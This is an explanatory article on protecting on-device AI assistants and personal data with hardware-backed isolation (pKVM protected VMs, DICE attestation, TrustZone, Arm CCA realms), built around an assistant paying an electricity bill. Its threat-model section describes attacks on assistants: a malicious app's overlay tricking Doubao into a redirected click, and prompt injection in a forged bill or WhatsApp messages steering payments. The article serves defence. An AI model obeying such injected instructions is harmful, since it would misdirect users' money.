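# Isolating AI agents and personal data on phones and computers with hardware-backed secure domains

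## What a phone assistant can reach and how phones separate software

An AI assistant on a phone or computer is software built on a language model that reads its user's data and takes actions through apps and online services. Phone security has mostly aimed to keep apps apart, so that a game, for example, cannot read the user's email. But an assistant is useful because it works across apps. Device makers have responded by moving the assistant's data, and in time its model and reasoning, into a *secure domain*, which is an execution environment whose memory the host operating system cannot read or change. The host operating system is the device's main system, such as Android, with its kernel, services and ordinary apps. Google's version for Android, AISeal, dates from October 2026, when *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) described a vault meant to protect personal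 data even after an attacker has taken over the whole host.

Suppose an electricity company emails a customer a $120 bill with an account number and a due date, and the customer tells the assistant on an Android phone to pay it.

Google now has a product for roughly this request. On 17 November 2026, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that the task mode of Gemini, Google's assistant, had become free in six countries. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, noted that the post's subheading included the words "pay the bills". One of Woodward's examples concerned electricity, though not payment. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini went through old statements to explain a surprise $389 bill and traced it to a heat pump that was switching on at around 4 p.m.,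 during peak pricing.

Paying the $120 involves at least six things that belong to the user, and probably a computer somewhere else:

- The mailbox, where the bill sits among years of other mail.
- A personal index, meaning a searchable store that ties together facts from many apps. Ang and Jiang mention a "knowledge graph" that connects emails, messages, calendar events and activity across apps. The assistant might use it to check that this company really supplies the user's home.
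- The model, which takes in the user's request and the text of the email together and produces the next step.
- The screen, if the assistant pays by operating the company's app or website.
- Login tokens, the strings that an app or website stores after sign-in so that the user need not type a password every time. Gemini can also sign into websites with the user's stored passwords, according to Rijo.
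- The payment credential. Gemini's task mode pays with digital tokens that stand in for supported cards, and the user can set a hard spending cap beforehand.
- Perhaps a cloud service. Google runs these tasks in a hardware-isolated virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system, and gives each account one that no other user shares, as Newsroom America reports.

The assistant can use the electricity company's app in two ways. The first is AppFunctions, which *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) presented in February. A developer publishes functions that an assistant can find and call on the device. A function for paying a bill might take an account number and an amount and return a receipt, and the assistant would see nothing else in the app. The second is screen automation, which needs no work from the developer. The assistant looks at the app's ordinary interface,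 then taps and scrolls as a person would. Google started it with food delivery, grocery and ride apps, so it may well not cover a utility's app yet.

In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) tried screen automation with Uber and two Indian delivery apps. Singh had to grant permission for each app separately, and could watch Gemini work in a small window or take over. Gemini stopped at the checkout page, so Singh made the final payment. The window runs on the phone and doesn't let Gemini see the rest of the device. However, Google processes the window's contents in the cloud, as 9to5Google reported in *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*.

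### Three meanings of "access"

An assistant that "has access to" a bank account could be able to read data, hold a credential, or cause an action, and each carries different dangers. Data includes the balance on the screen and the account number in an email, and it can't be recalled once a copy has left the phone. A credential is a secret, such as a password or a signing key, that works for whoever has it. An assistant may not need a secret to cause an action. If the user has already signed in to the electricity company's app, anything that can press Pay can spend money, because the app supplies the stored login.

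Android already lets an app use a credential without holding it. Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) describes the Android Keystore, which keeps cryptographic keys in a trusted execution environment, an area that processor hardware and firmware keep apart from the main operating system. An app can have the Keystore sign a payment message but never receives the key. An attacker who takes over the app therefore cannot copy the key to another machine, but can still obtain signatures while in control of the app, unless the developer requires a fingerprint or face check to use the key.

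Android's permission system also separates reading the screen from acting on it, although an assistant may hold both permissions. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined Doubao Mobile Assistant, a commercial product built into the phone's system software. A single component of Doubao holds both READ_FRAME_BUFFER, which lets it copy what the screen shows, and INJECT_EVENTS, which lets it produce taps that apps cannot reliably distinguish from a person's. The assistant refused to transfer money in the researchers' tests because of guardrails its maker had added, but INJECT_EVENTS allows taps on any button, including a Pay button.

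Paying the electricity bill requires very little access by comparison. The assistant needs to read one email and trigger one $120 payment to one payee, and it doesn't need to hold any credentials.

### Processes, the sandbox and the kernel

A running program is a *process*, with its own region of memory. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, starts processes, hands out memory and controls files and hardware. Android uses the Linux kernel. Traditional desktop systems gave each program more or less the full powers of the user who started it, so installing an email program meant trusting its developer with everything else on the machine. Android gives each app its own user ID, as though every app were a different person sharing the computer. The Android Open Source Project calls this separation the *Application Sandbox*. By default, apps cannot interact with one another and have only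 limited access to the operating system.

Suppose a torch app tries to open the database where the mail app keeps the electricity bill. To open a file, an app has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Since Android 8.0, a filter called seccomp has limited which system calls apps can make, but it allows those that open files. The kernel then compares the torch app's user ID with that of the file's owner and denies access because they differ.

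This comparison does not protect the mail app's file if a careless developer marks it as readable by everyone, and malware often exploited such mistakes in email clients. SELinux, a further layer of rules in the kernel, removes this weakness. Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design* explains that every object the kernel manages has a security label, and that a system-wide policy lists what each process may do to objects with each label. An app cannot loosen the policy for its own files, and the policy restricts even processes that run with administrator rights. In Android 5.0, all third-party apps shared one SELinux category, so Android relied mostly on user IDs to keep them apart. Since Android 9, each app written for that version or later has had its own category.

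### Privilege levels and the trusted computing base

The kernel compares user IDs, applies the seccomp filter and enforces the SELinux policy. It can control apps because the processor gives it more privilege than it gives them. Nearly all phones use the Arm architecture, which defines four privilege levels, called Exception levels. The architecture does not specify which software runs at which level, but Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022) describes the usual arrangement.

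| Level | Usual occupant | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Apps | Their own computation |
| EL1 | Operating system kernel | The memory map that apps run under |
| EL2 | Hypervisor | Virtual machines, including the settings of their kernels |
| EL3 | Firmware | Switching between the processor's security states |

In normal operation, the processor's exception level rises only when it takes an exception, which means it stops the current code and jumps to a routine that more privileged software set up beforehand. A system call is a deliberate exception from EL0 to EL1.

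Phones separate memory on the same principle. Programs use virtual addresses, and the processor's memory management unit looks up each address in a set of tables to find the real location in the memory chips. Apps and the kernel share one configuration of this unit, which code at EL0 cannot change. The torch app cannot read the mail app's memory because the kernel has put no entry for that memory in the torch app's tables.

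Suppose an attacker finds a bug in the kernel, perhaps in a graphics driver, and gets code running at EL1. The attacker can add the missing entry and read the bill straight out of the mail app's memory. The attacker could also change the torch app's user ID in the kernel's records or disable SELinux. The sandbox's checks may keep running, but they rely on records that the attacker can now change. Encryption of stored files doesn't stop the attacker on a phone in use, because the keys that protect emails and messages become available once the user unlocks it. A compromised kernel therefore defeats the app sandbox entirely, while a compromised app ordinarily does not.

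The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means that the guarantee relies on a component, whether or not it is reliable. If the guarantee is that no other app reads the electricity bill, the base contains the processor, the firmware, any hypervisor, the whole Linux kernel with its drivers, and the system services privileged enough to look inside apps. One exploitable mistake in any of these may be enough to break the guarantee.

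A *hypervisor*, software below the kernel that divides memory and processor time among virtual machines, can shrink the trusted computing base. Because higher levels control lower ones, a hypervisor at EL2 can withhold memory from a kernel much as the kernel withholds memory from apps. Android's small hypervisor, pKVM, withholds the memory of the virtual machines it protects from the host's kernel, and AISeal builds on pKVM. The host's kernel is then no longer part of the trusted computing base for keeping those machines' contents secret.

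The contents of the trusted computing base depend on the guarantee. Guaranteeing that the $120 goes to the electricity company is different from guaranteeing that no other software reads the bill. For the payment guarantee to hold, the model has to interpret the email correctly, the company's app or website has to be genuine, and the payment approval screen has to show the true payee. Removing the kernel from the base does not improve the model's interpretation of the email.

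### Six adversaries

Whether a protection works depends on the threat. Six threats matter for the electricity bill, and one of them involves no attacker.

A *malicious app* starts inside its own sandbox, with whatever permissions the user has granted it. Zou and colleagues gave a test app permission to draw over other apps and to use Android's accessibility service, which lets software read and operate the screen on a user's behalf. The test app waited until Doubao opened Gmail on a hidden display, then drew a false warning about network lag that only the assistant could see. When the assistant clicked "Refresh", the app redirected the click to an action the attacker had chosen, such as confirming a subscription. The attack needed no flaw in the kernel. Some malicious apps also steal the one-time codes that banks send by text message. Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security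 Protections* (2026) reports that Android now makes apps with permission to read texts wait three hours for such codes.

In a *compromised operating system*, the attacker's code runs in the kernel or in a highly privileged service. The attacker can read ordinary apps' memory, watch the screen and inject taps. Defending against this is the main reason for building secure domains.

A *person holding the phone* may be a thief who watched the owner type the PIN, or a relative who picked the phone up unlocked. Android's Identity Check requires a fingerprint or face for certain sensitive actions, even from someone who knows the PIN, and Android 17 allows fewer PIN guesses on supported devices, with longer waits between them, according to Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave*. An assistant makes misuse easier because someone with the unlocked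 phone can tell it to pay a different bill, and it has no basis for refusing unless it checks who is asking.

The *author of a message the assistant reads* needs neither code on the phone nor physical access to it. This attacker uses *prompt injection*, which means placing text in content that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. A forged bill, for example, might contain a line telling the assistant to send the payment to a new account. Caswell (2026), in *Google Gemini security flaw lets hackers hijack your Android phone via WhatsApp*, reported a case in which the text arrived through WhatsApp messages. In April, Google (2026) described a small number of injections on websites that aimed to steal data, most of them less sophisticated than what researchers had already published. This offers little reassurance to people who pay bills by email, because a fraudster can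 write to them directly.

The *service provider* runs the cloud computers that the assistant uses. Even an honest provider can count as an adversary in the analysis, because its employees, or an intruder in its systems, could read whatever the technology allows. In a beta version of the Google app, 9to5Google found a notice that trained reviewers look at screenshots from Gemini's work in apps, depending on the user's activity setting. The provider may also keep data after a task ends. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced a persistent store of personal context in Google's cloud, with protections meant to match those on the device.

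The last case is the *assistant that errs unprompted*, without anyone deceiving it. Zou and colleagues saw Doubao misidentify buttons on web pages and links in emails, and Woodward acknowledged that Google's testing had not eliminated every mistake in Gemini's tasks. With the electricity bill, the assistant might pay last month's statement again or read $120.00 as $12,000, even if the mail app, the kernel and the payment service all worked correctly.

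## Protected virtual machines and how they prove what they run

AISeal keeps the assistant's data in a *protected virtual machine* (pVM), a guest system that runs its own kernel and whose memory the host, Android, cannot read. The *Android Virtualization Framework* (AVF) provides the components and interfaces that create and manage pVMs, and the pKVM hypervisor isolates them.

An ordinary virtual machine would not stop Android from inspecting what runs inside it. *Virtual Machine as a core Android Primitive* (Patil and Ang, 2023) distinguishes one-way isolation, in which Android can inspect the guest, from two-way isolation, in which neither side can reach the other except through agreed channels. One-way isolation suits a program that might harm the phone, but the assistant's personal index, which may include an account number with the electricity company, needs two-way isolation.

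AVF first appeared in Android 13 on Google's Pixel phones. Android Authority later reported that Google would require new chipsets launching with Android 15 to support it, though the wording implied that a chipset could support AVF without supporting protected guests. Phone makers can also use a hypervisor other than pKVM. Qualcomm, for example, has used its own, Gunyah.

### Demoting the kernel

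KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, normally lets the host kernel read all guest memory. pKVM removes this access, and the Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* describes how it is set up when the phone boots. The bootloader verifies the kernel image, which also contains pKVM's code, and starts the kernel at EL2, the hypervisor's privilege level. The kernel installs pKVM there, drops to EL1 and continues booting Android. After that, the kernel can reach pKVM only through *hypercalls*, which are requests to the hypervisor, much as an app's system calls are requests to the kernel.

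pKVM has to trust the kernel until the demotion, and the bootloader's check of the image is the basis for that trust. Afterwards pKVM treats the kernel as potentially hostile.

The gain comes from pKVM being much smaller than the Linux kernel. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Security* page, the part of pKVM that runs at EL2 has roughly 10,000 lines of code, while the Linux kernel has 20 million. Patil and Ang gave a much smaller ratio, about 50 to 1, so the two sources presumably counted different things. By either count, pKVM has far less code that could contain an exploitable mistake. Google has also obtained SESIP Level 5, a high-level security certification, for pKVM.

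### A second set of page tables

The processor handles memory in blocks called pages, typically 4 kilobytes each. On a phone with pKVM, the kernel's page tables give an *intermediate physical address* for a program's data instead of its real location. The processor looks up this address in a second set of tables, which either gives the real location or forbids access. Only code at EL2 can change these second tables.

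Standard KVM applies the second-stage tables while a guest runs and switches them off while the host runs. pKVM leaves them on for the host too. The host's second-stage table keeps page numbers the same, so intermediate page 6 is real page 6. pKVM uses the table to control which pages the host can access and to record the owner of each page the host cannot use.

*Protected KVM on arm64* (Perret, 2022) lists four states a page can be in for each possible owner: exclusively owned, owned but shared with someone else, borrowed from its owner, or inaccessible. A *donation* makes the page inaccessible to the giver and exclusively owned by the receiver. *Sharing* does not change the owner and lets one other party borrow the page.

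In a simplified example, a phone has seven pages of memory. During startup, pKVM claims page 1 for its own tables and removes it from the host's table, which leaves the host owning pages 2 to 7. When Android starts the assistant's guest, the host donates pages 4, 6 and 7. For each page, pKVM confirms that the host owns it exclusively, replaces its entry in the host's table with the guest's ID number and adds an entry to the guest's table. The guest's kernel numbers its pages 0, 1 and 2, and the guest's second-stage table maps these to 4, 6 and 7, so the scattered pages look like one continuous block to the guest. The guest then shares page 7 with the host so that they can exchange messages.

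| Page | Contents | Owner | Host's access | Guest's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pKVM's tables | pKVM | None | None |
| 2 | Mail app | Host | Yes | None |
| 3 | Android's kernel | Host | Yes | None |
| 4 | Guest's kernel | Guest | None | Yes |
| 5 | Free | Host | Yes | None |
| 6 | Index with the account number | Guest | None | Yes |
| 7 | Messages | Guest | Yes, borrowed | Yes |

Suppose an attacker has code running in Android's kernel and wants to read page 6. The attacker can still edit the first-stage tables, so they add an entry that maps an unused virtual address to page 6. When the attacker's code reads that address, the first lookup succeeds, but the second fails because the host's second-stage table has no valid entry for page 6. The processor then stops the read and jumps to pKVM.

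pKVM fills in the host's table only as the host uses its pages, so a missing entry doesn't always mean an attack. pKVM checks the ID stored in the entry. If the ID were the host's, pKVM would add the mapping and let the read continue. Here it is the guest's, so pKVM raises an exception in the host. If an ordinary app attempted the read, Android's kernel would normally end that app. If the kernel itself attempted it, the phone might crash and restart, but the attacker would learn nothing. In 2022, Perret described a debugging tool that crashed the whole machine by causing the kernel to access a guest's private memory.

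The attacker cannot rewrite the second-stage table either, because it is on page 1. Page 2 is an easier target because the mail app keeps its own copy of the bill there, in host memory, and pKVM does not protect that copy.

### Sharing pages and wiping them

A guest selects which of its pages to share, but it can share only whole pages. Sharing a 200-byte reply would expose anything else on the same 4-kilobyte page, perhaps including the account number. Android also connects guests to virtual disks and similar devices through a standard called virtio, which is designed for a host that can read any guest memory. Protected guests therefore set aside a fixed window of shared memory, page 7 in the example, and copy data into and out of it.

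A subtler leak can occur when a guest accesses an address with no memory behind it. The host normally receives details of the failed instruction, which may include register contents, so that it can emulate a device at that address. pKVM treats such an access as fatal unless the guest has already declared that the host may handle that address range.

When the guest shuts down, pKVM marks its pages for return to the host. The host requests them one at a time, and pKVM overwrites each page before restoring the host's access. Perret explained that pKVM can't process the whole guest in one step because nothing can interrupt code at EL2 while it runs. If the phone restarts before the wiping is finished, the memory of all protected guests is still wiped before the operating system's bootloader runs.

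### Devices that bypass the processor's tables

Some hardware, such as a storage controller, can read and write memory without going through the processor's page tables, which is called *direct memory access*. A compromised host could have such a device copy page 6 into page 5, and then read page 5 itself. To prevent this, pKVM requires an IOMMU, a separate unit that checks the memory accesses of every such device. Chip makers have to meet this and other requirements before they can support pKVM, and the Android Open Source Project states that AVF can't provide confidentiality unless these requirements are met.

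IOMMU drivers would add a lot of chip-specific code to the hypervisor, so pKVM controls the permissions but leaves tasks such as power management to the host. The hardware must then prevent the host from bypassing those permissions, for example by resetting a device.

The host could also try to reach page 6 indirectly through TrustZone, the protected area that Arm processors reserve for highly privileged software. The host can ask software there to work on a buffer at a given memory address. If the host gives an address in page 6 and the software doesn't check who owns the page, the software becomes a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. pKVM intercepts all such requests and checks the host's rights before any memory is shared through the standard interface.

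The trusted computing base for keeping page 6 secret therefore still includes the processor, the bootloader, the firmware at EL3, the software in TrustZone, the IOMMUs, pKVM and the guest's own code. In *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android*, Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues (2026) do not count AVF as a trusted execution environment, partly because one hypervisor bug could expose every guest.

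### Starting a guest

Isolation alone doesn't give a guest any secrets of its own. Android's kernel starts the guest and chooses the files it boots from, so the host could supply a doctored assistant, and any key the host passed in would be a key the host had seen. Android's answer is pvmfw, a small piece of firmware that is always the first code to run in a protected guest. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* explains how it gets there:

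1. While the phone is starting, the bootloader verifies pvmfw, loads it into memory and attaches the secrets it will need. pKVM then removes this memory from the host's map.
2. Later, Android asks for a guest. An ordinary host program called crosvm, the *virtual machine monitor*, reserves memory and loads a kernel image and a description of the guest's virtual hardware.
3. pKVM copies pvmfw into the guest's memory and makes the processor start there. The host cannot skip this step.
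4. pvmfw checks the hardware description, since the host wrote it, and verifies the signature on the guest's kernel.
5. If everything passes, pvmfw derives the guest's secrets and hands control to the kernel. If anything fails, it aborts.

A tampered kernel therefore fails at step 4. The host could still start a genuine guest at an inconvenient moment, or start ten of them, and the code would pass pvmfw's check.

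### Secrets that depend on the software

pvmfw computes the guest's secrets with a scheme called the *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, or DICE. It starts from a secret unique to each device, which becomes inaccessible after the earliest stage of startup has used it. That stage hashes the next piece of software, producing a short fingerprint of it, and mixes the fingerprint with the device secret to make a new secret. Each later stage repeats the procedure with the secret it received, so the chain runs from the hardware through the bootloader and pvmfw to the guest's system and finally the app code inside it. As Constantinescu and Brazdil (2022), in *Android Virtualization Framework*, pointed out, the guest's final secret is neither a random number nor something kept in a key store. The phone can recompute it at each start.

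Google's *Open Profile for DICE* derives two secrets at each stage. Leaving out some fixed labels, the formulas are:

```
A[n+1] = KDF(A[n], H(code + config + authority + mode + hidden))
S[n+1] = KDF(S[n], H(authority + mode + hidden))
```

A is the attestation secret and S is the sealing secret. Both start as the device secret. H is the hash function. KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and a hash into a new 32-byte secret and can't practically be reversed. The plus signs join the inputs end to end. "Code" is a fingerprint of the software about to run, "config" covers settings such as its version, and "authority" identifies the keys trusted to sign it. "Mode" is normal, debug, recovery or not configured. "Hidden" covers stable values that appear in no certificate, such as one that changes at a factory reset.

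If Google changes one line of the assistant's code in the guest and signs the new version with the same key, the code fingerprint changes, so secret A changes. Secret S stays the same, so the new version can still open the index that the old one encrypted. If an attacker signs a modified assistant with a different key and manages to run it, the authority value differs, so both secrets change. Starting the genuine assistant in debug mode also changes both.

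The sealing secret S does not depend on the code, so any code that ran under the original authority, mode and hidden values would receive the same secret. The scheme therefore needs a working signature check. Each stage must also destroy or lock away its secrets before the next stage starts, or an intruder in a later stage could use them to impersonate other software.

### Sealed storage and old versions

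*Sealing* means encrypting data so that only the same program, on the same device and in the same state, can decrypt it. The guest derives its storage keys from the sealing secret and a random value created at its first start, so a second guest with identical software gets different keys. The guest can store the encrypted index on the phone's ordinary storage, which the host controls.

Signatures don't stop a compromised host from running an old but genuine version. Suppose version 7 of the assistant's guest has a bug that leaks bills, and version 8 fixes it. The same company signed both, so the host could keep a copy of version 7, start it after the update and exploit the bug. Up to Android 14, each guest recorded the exact fingerprints of its software and refused to start with anything else. This prevented a return to version 7, but it also meant that no guest could be updated and keep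 its data.

The Android Open Source Project's *Updatable VM* describes a mechanism, introduced in Android 15, that allows updates but not downgrades. The guest generates a second, random secret and stores it with a service called Secretkeeper, which typically runs in TrustZone. The storage keys depend on both this secret and the sealing secret. Secretkeeper releases the second secret only if the guest's signing authority and mode match the stored policy and its security version is no lower than the stored minimum. The minimum rises as newer versions collect the secret, so version 7 can still get it until version 8 has run for the first time and collected it. This prevents downgrades only if the developer raised the security version along with the fix.

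The host carries encrypted messages between the guest and Secretkeeper. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Secretkeeper* page, the bootloader obtains Secretkeeper's public key at startup, and pvmfw checks that the host has passed on the right key. A fake Secretkeeper run by the host would therefore fail the check.

Phones without Secretkeeper fall back on the exact fingerprints. A commit message in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF)* repository describes an attack on these phones in which the host falsely reports that Secretkeeper is available, pvmfw leaves rollback protection to Secretkeeper, and an old, compromised image obtains the secret. The fix makes the decision to defer protection one of DICE's hidden inputs, so a guest started under the false report now receives different secrets, which won't open the old data.

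None of this fully prevents a compromised host from restoring an older version of the stored data. Microdroid, Android's standard guest system, encrypts its storage volume but has no rollback protection for individual blocks. The host could save an encrypted block while the bill is marked unpaid, wait for the assistant to pay the $120, and then put the old block back. Unless the assistant checks with the electricity company or keeps a protected counter, it may see the bill as unpaid and pay again.

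### Microdroid and the channels to the host

Microdroid is a stripped-down version of Android that the Android Open Source Project designed for running part of an app in isolation. Developers can move sensitive code into a guest without building an operating system around it. Microdroid runs native code and supports familiar tools such as SELinux and Android's keystore, but not Android's Java interfaces or graphics. An assistant in Microdroid can therefore prepare a payment but can't draw the screen where the user approves it. Moving existing AI software into Microdroid also takes work, because code in a pVM has to follow a new programming model, as *AnBridge* notes (Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, 2026).

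Android lets only apps signed with the phone's platform key create these guests, so the electricity company couldn't run its own app in one. Apps that can create guests still can't bring their own kernel, because only images signed by Google or the device's vendor may boot.

A guest reaches the host mainly through *vsock*, a network connection that stays inside the phone. Binder, the system that Android's components normally use to call one another's functions, runs on top of vsock. A host app might call a function in the guest to find out which account the bill belongs to, and receive only the answer. AuthFS checks each piece of an input file against a known fingerprint, which lets the guest detect changes made by the host. This works well for a program library that shipped with the phone, but not for a new electricity bill, because nobody gave the guest a fingerprint of the bill in advance.

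Normally, only Android's VirtualizationService can open a channel to a guest. But VirtualizationService runs on the host, and the Android Open Source Project lists this restriction among those that fail once the host is compromised. An attacker in the kernel could then connect to the assistant's guest and call the same functions as the legitimate app. A guest therefore also has to treat its callers as possibly hostile, because pKVM would still block every read of page 6 but would not stop a carelessly written function from returning the entire index through page 7.

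pKVM also doesn't separate programs inside one guest from each other. This matters for AISeal, because Ang and Jiang describe a "multi-tenant" vault in which databases, models and agents share a single protected environment. Separating those services from one another is up to access controls inside the guest.

### What attestation proves

*Attestation* is signed evidence of which code a domain loaded on a genuine device. It lets an outside party decide whether to trust a guest. For example, before a payment company's server sends the assistant's guest a payment token for the electricity bill, the company wants to know that the recipient is the assistant in a protected guest and not malware on the host.

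The server first sends a *challenge*, a fresh value that prevents anyone from replaying an old certificate. The assistant's code passes the challenge to AVF and requests a certificate. A small intermediary guest, the RKP VM, compares the assistant's chain of DICE certificates with its own. A key-provisioning server, such as Google's, has already verified the RKP VM by checking that the phone's root public key was registered at the factory. The assistant ends up with a certificate chain and a private key that only its guest holds.

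The certificate contains the challenge, a yes-or-no field showing whether every stage started in normal mode, and a list of the guest's software packages. Each entry in the list gives a name, a security version, a fingerprint of the code and a fingerprint of the signing authority. According to the Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation*, the system currently supports only Microdroid guests, and Android has strongly recommended the feature to manufacturers since version 15 without requiring it.

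Attestation catches some attacks. If someone alters the assistant so that it forwards every bill to a stranger, its code fingerprint no longer matches the one the payment company expects. The company's server has to get the expected fingerprint from a source it trusts, since a fingerprint alone doesn't show whether the code is genuine. Attestation also helps with phones whose owners have unlocked the bootloader and can replace pKVM. Unlocking wipes the user's data and invalidates the guests' private data, and a server can see the phone's verified-boot state in a separate key attestation certificate.

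But malware on the host could forward the server's challenge to the genuine assistant and present the resulting certificate as its own. Checking the certificate therefore does little to protect the payment token unless the server also encrypts the token to the key in the certificate. The malware can then relay the encrypted token but can't read it.

Suppose next that the genuine assistant has a bug in the code that reads email attachments. Its fingerprint still matches, because the developer built and signed the version with the bug. A server can reject old security versions after someone discovers the bug, but the certificate doesn't reveal it before then. The certificate also doesn't show that the program still behaves as it did when it loaded. Microdroid forbids memory that is both writable and executable, which makes it harder to inject new code into a running guest, but an attacker may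 be able to misuse code that is already there. A prompt injection in the bill could also change what the assistant does without changing any code.

The certificate may not identify the language model that the guest runs. It lists the software packages that the guest loads, in the formats Android uses for apps and system components. If the model ships inside one of those packages, the package's fingerprint would cover it. If the guest instead downloads the model as a separate data file, the list need not identify it, and two assistants with identical certificates could be running different models. To prevent this, the developer would have to have the attested code check the model's fingerprint before using it.

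Even if the code and the model are exactly right, the input may be false. The email reaches the guest through the host, and a compromised host could replace the electricity company's account number on the way. The certificate would still be valid and accurate if the assistant then paid the wrong account. The host also supplies the guest's virtual clock, so it could make a bill look overdue. Encrypting and signing messages between the electricity company and the guest would prevent the host from changing the account number, but most bills don't arrive that way.

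Finally, a legitimate bill can still lead to a wrong payment if the model misreads it, for example by reading $120.00 as $12,000. Attestation shows which software made the mistake, which could help an investigator afterwards, but it gives the payment server no reason to reject the amount.

### Availability

AVF is designed to keep a guest's contents secret and unaltered, but it doesn't guarantee that the guest will run. Android's kernel schedules each guest's processor time, and a malicious host can give a guest none. The host also handles interrupts, the signals that tell a processor something needs attention, and can deliver too few or too many. crosvm supplies the guest's memory and virtual devices, including any network card, and can withhold them. Even without an attack, Android may end the crosvm process if the phone runs short of memory, which also stops the guest.

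Google's engineers deliberately left scheduling to the Android host. A scheduler is large and complicated, and putting one in pKVM would add a lot of code to the trusted computing base. This choice also prevents a misbehaving guest from taking over the phone, since Android can always stop it and reclaim its resources.

Storage has the same limitation. Secretkeeper must detect attempts by Android to alter secrets or restore old ones, but a malicious Android may be able to delete the secrets, which would make the guest's encrypted index permanently unreadable.

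If the host stops the guest, the simplest consequence is that the electricity bill is paid late. The host could do more harm by halting the assistant after it sends the $120 but before it records the receipt, because the restarted assistant may then be unable to determine whether it has paid. The payment service can make a retry safe by giving each bill a unique reference and rejecting a second charge for the same reference. This works even if the guest has lost its own record.

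## TrustZone, Arm realms and separate security chips

The assistant's guest can hold the personal index, but the key that signs the $120 payment is usually stored outside it. Most Android phones keep Android Keystore keys in the *secure world*, a second state that Arm's TrustZone extensions add to the main processor.

In the *normal world*, the processor runs Android, its apps, pKVM and the protected guests. In the *secure world*, it runs a separate, small operating system and a few programs called trusted applications. Code in the secure world can read both normal and secure memory, but code in the normal world cannot read secure memory. Google's operating system for the secure world is Trusty, which runs on the same processor as Android, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android security features*.

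Suppose the electricity company's app uses the Keystore to sign a payment message. Android's kernel executes an instruction that passes control to the *monitor*, the firmware at EL3. The monitor switches the processor to the secure world, a trusted application signs the message, and the monitor switches back. Fingerprint checks work in much the same way. A trusted application compares the new scan to the stored one and sends Android the result.

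The secure world can also have its own interrupts, which start its operating system even while Android is running. Arm (2025) therefore lists availability among the guarantees the secure world can offer. A protected guest lacks this guarantee because Android can always deny it processor time.

### Why a large assistant fits badly in the secure world

Chip makers and phone manufacturers write trusted applications while they develop a phone. These programs can reach the device's secrets, so the Android Open Source Project expects each to carry a signature from someone the phone's user trusts, usually the manufacturer. This is reasonable for a signing program that hardly changes in five years, but an assistant's developer may want to release a new version every few weeks and would need each manufacturer's cooperation every time. The secure world's operating system also varies between phones.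 The Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE* notes that other vendors have traditionally supplied theirs as ready-built binaries or developed them internally.

The secure world's privileges are a bigger problem, because moving the assistant there would bring hostile input much closer to the phone's most valuable secrets. An assistant reads email from strangers, and the code that opens attachments is a likely place for an exploitable bug. An attacker who used such a bug to take over the assistant and then the secure operating system could read all of Android's memory and perhaps use the payment keys too.

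Memory is also a constraint. According to *FlexServe* (2026), a paper about a system for running language models on phones, TrustZone can mark only a few continuous regions of memory as secure, for example eight. Permanently reserving 8 GB for a model would slow down ordinary apps considerably. Releasing the memory after each answer lengthened the wait for the first piece of output by a factor of 2.54 with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The model also runs much more slowly if the secure world can't use the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip designed for AI calculations.

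*TZ-LLM* (2025) presents a research system that gets around some of these limits by growing and shrinking secure memory as needed and letting the two worlds take turns on the NPU. A language model can therefore run in TrustZone, but this doesn't remove the manufacturer's control or the secure world's access to Android's memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys hardware protection for agents and finds TrustZone useful for narrow, valuable parts of an assistant, but finds little evidence for running a whole assistant there.

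### Realms and the granule protection table

Mordaunt (2026) explains in *Confidential Computing on Arm* that TrustZone's secure world is a single, fixed domain that typically belongs to the platform's vendor, and that it can't hold many programs that must be protected from one another. Arm's newer *Confidential Compute Architecture* (CCA) adds protected virtual machines called *realms*. Android can create a realm when it needs one and destroy it afterwards, as it does with a pVM.

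CCA divides the processor's work among four worlds. It keeps the normal and secure worlds and adds a *realm world* for realms and a separate *root world* for the monitor. Each page-sized block of memory, or *granule*, belongs to one world at a time.

| Code running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
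| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The *granule protection table* records which world owns each granule of memory. Only code in the root world can change it, and the processor checks it on each memory access, after using the page tables to find the physical address.

Suppose the assistant's guest is a realm, and page 6 again holds the index with the account number. Android's hypervisor offers page 6 to the *Realm Management Monitor* (RMM), firmware that runs at EL2 in the realm world. The RMM calls the monitor to change the page's owner from the normal world to the realm world. The monitor updates the granule protection table and makes every processor core discard its cached copy of the old entry. The RMM then adds page 6 to the realm's second-stage page table.

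An attacker now takes over Android's kernel and pKVM as well. They can edit both sets of page tables in the normal world so that both lookups lead to page 6. The processor still blocks the read, because page 6 belongs to the realm world and the request came from the normal world. With an ordinary pVM, the same attacker would have obtained the account number. Arm's equivalent of the IOMMU also checks the granule protection table, so the attacker can't use a storage controller to copy the page either.

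The Linux kernel documentation's *Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* compares the RMM to a hypervisor, but the hypervisor in the normal world still decides when a realm runs and how much memory it gets. The RMM checks that hypervisor's requests before carrying them out, and wipes memory before returning it. A compromised Android can therefore still prevent the assistant from paying the bill, just as it can with a pVM.

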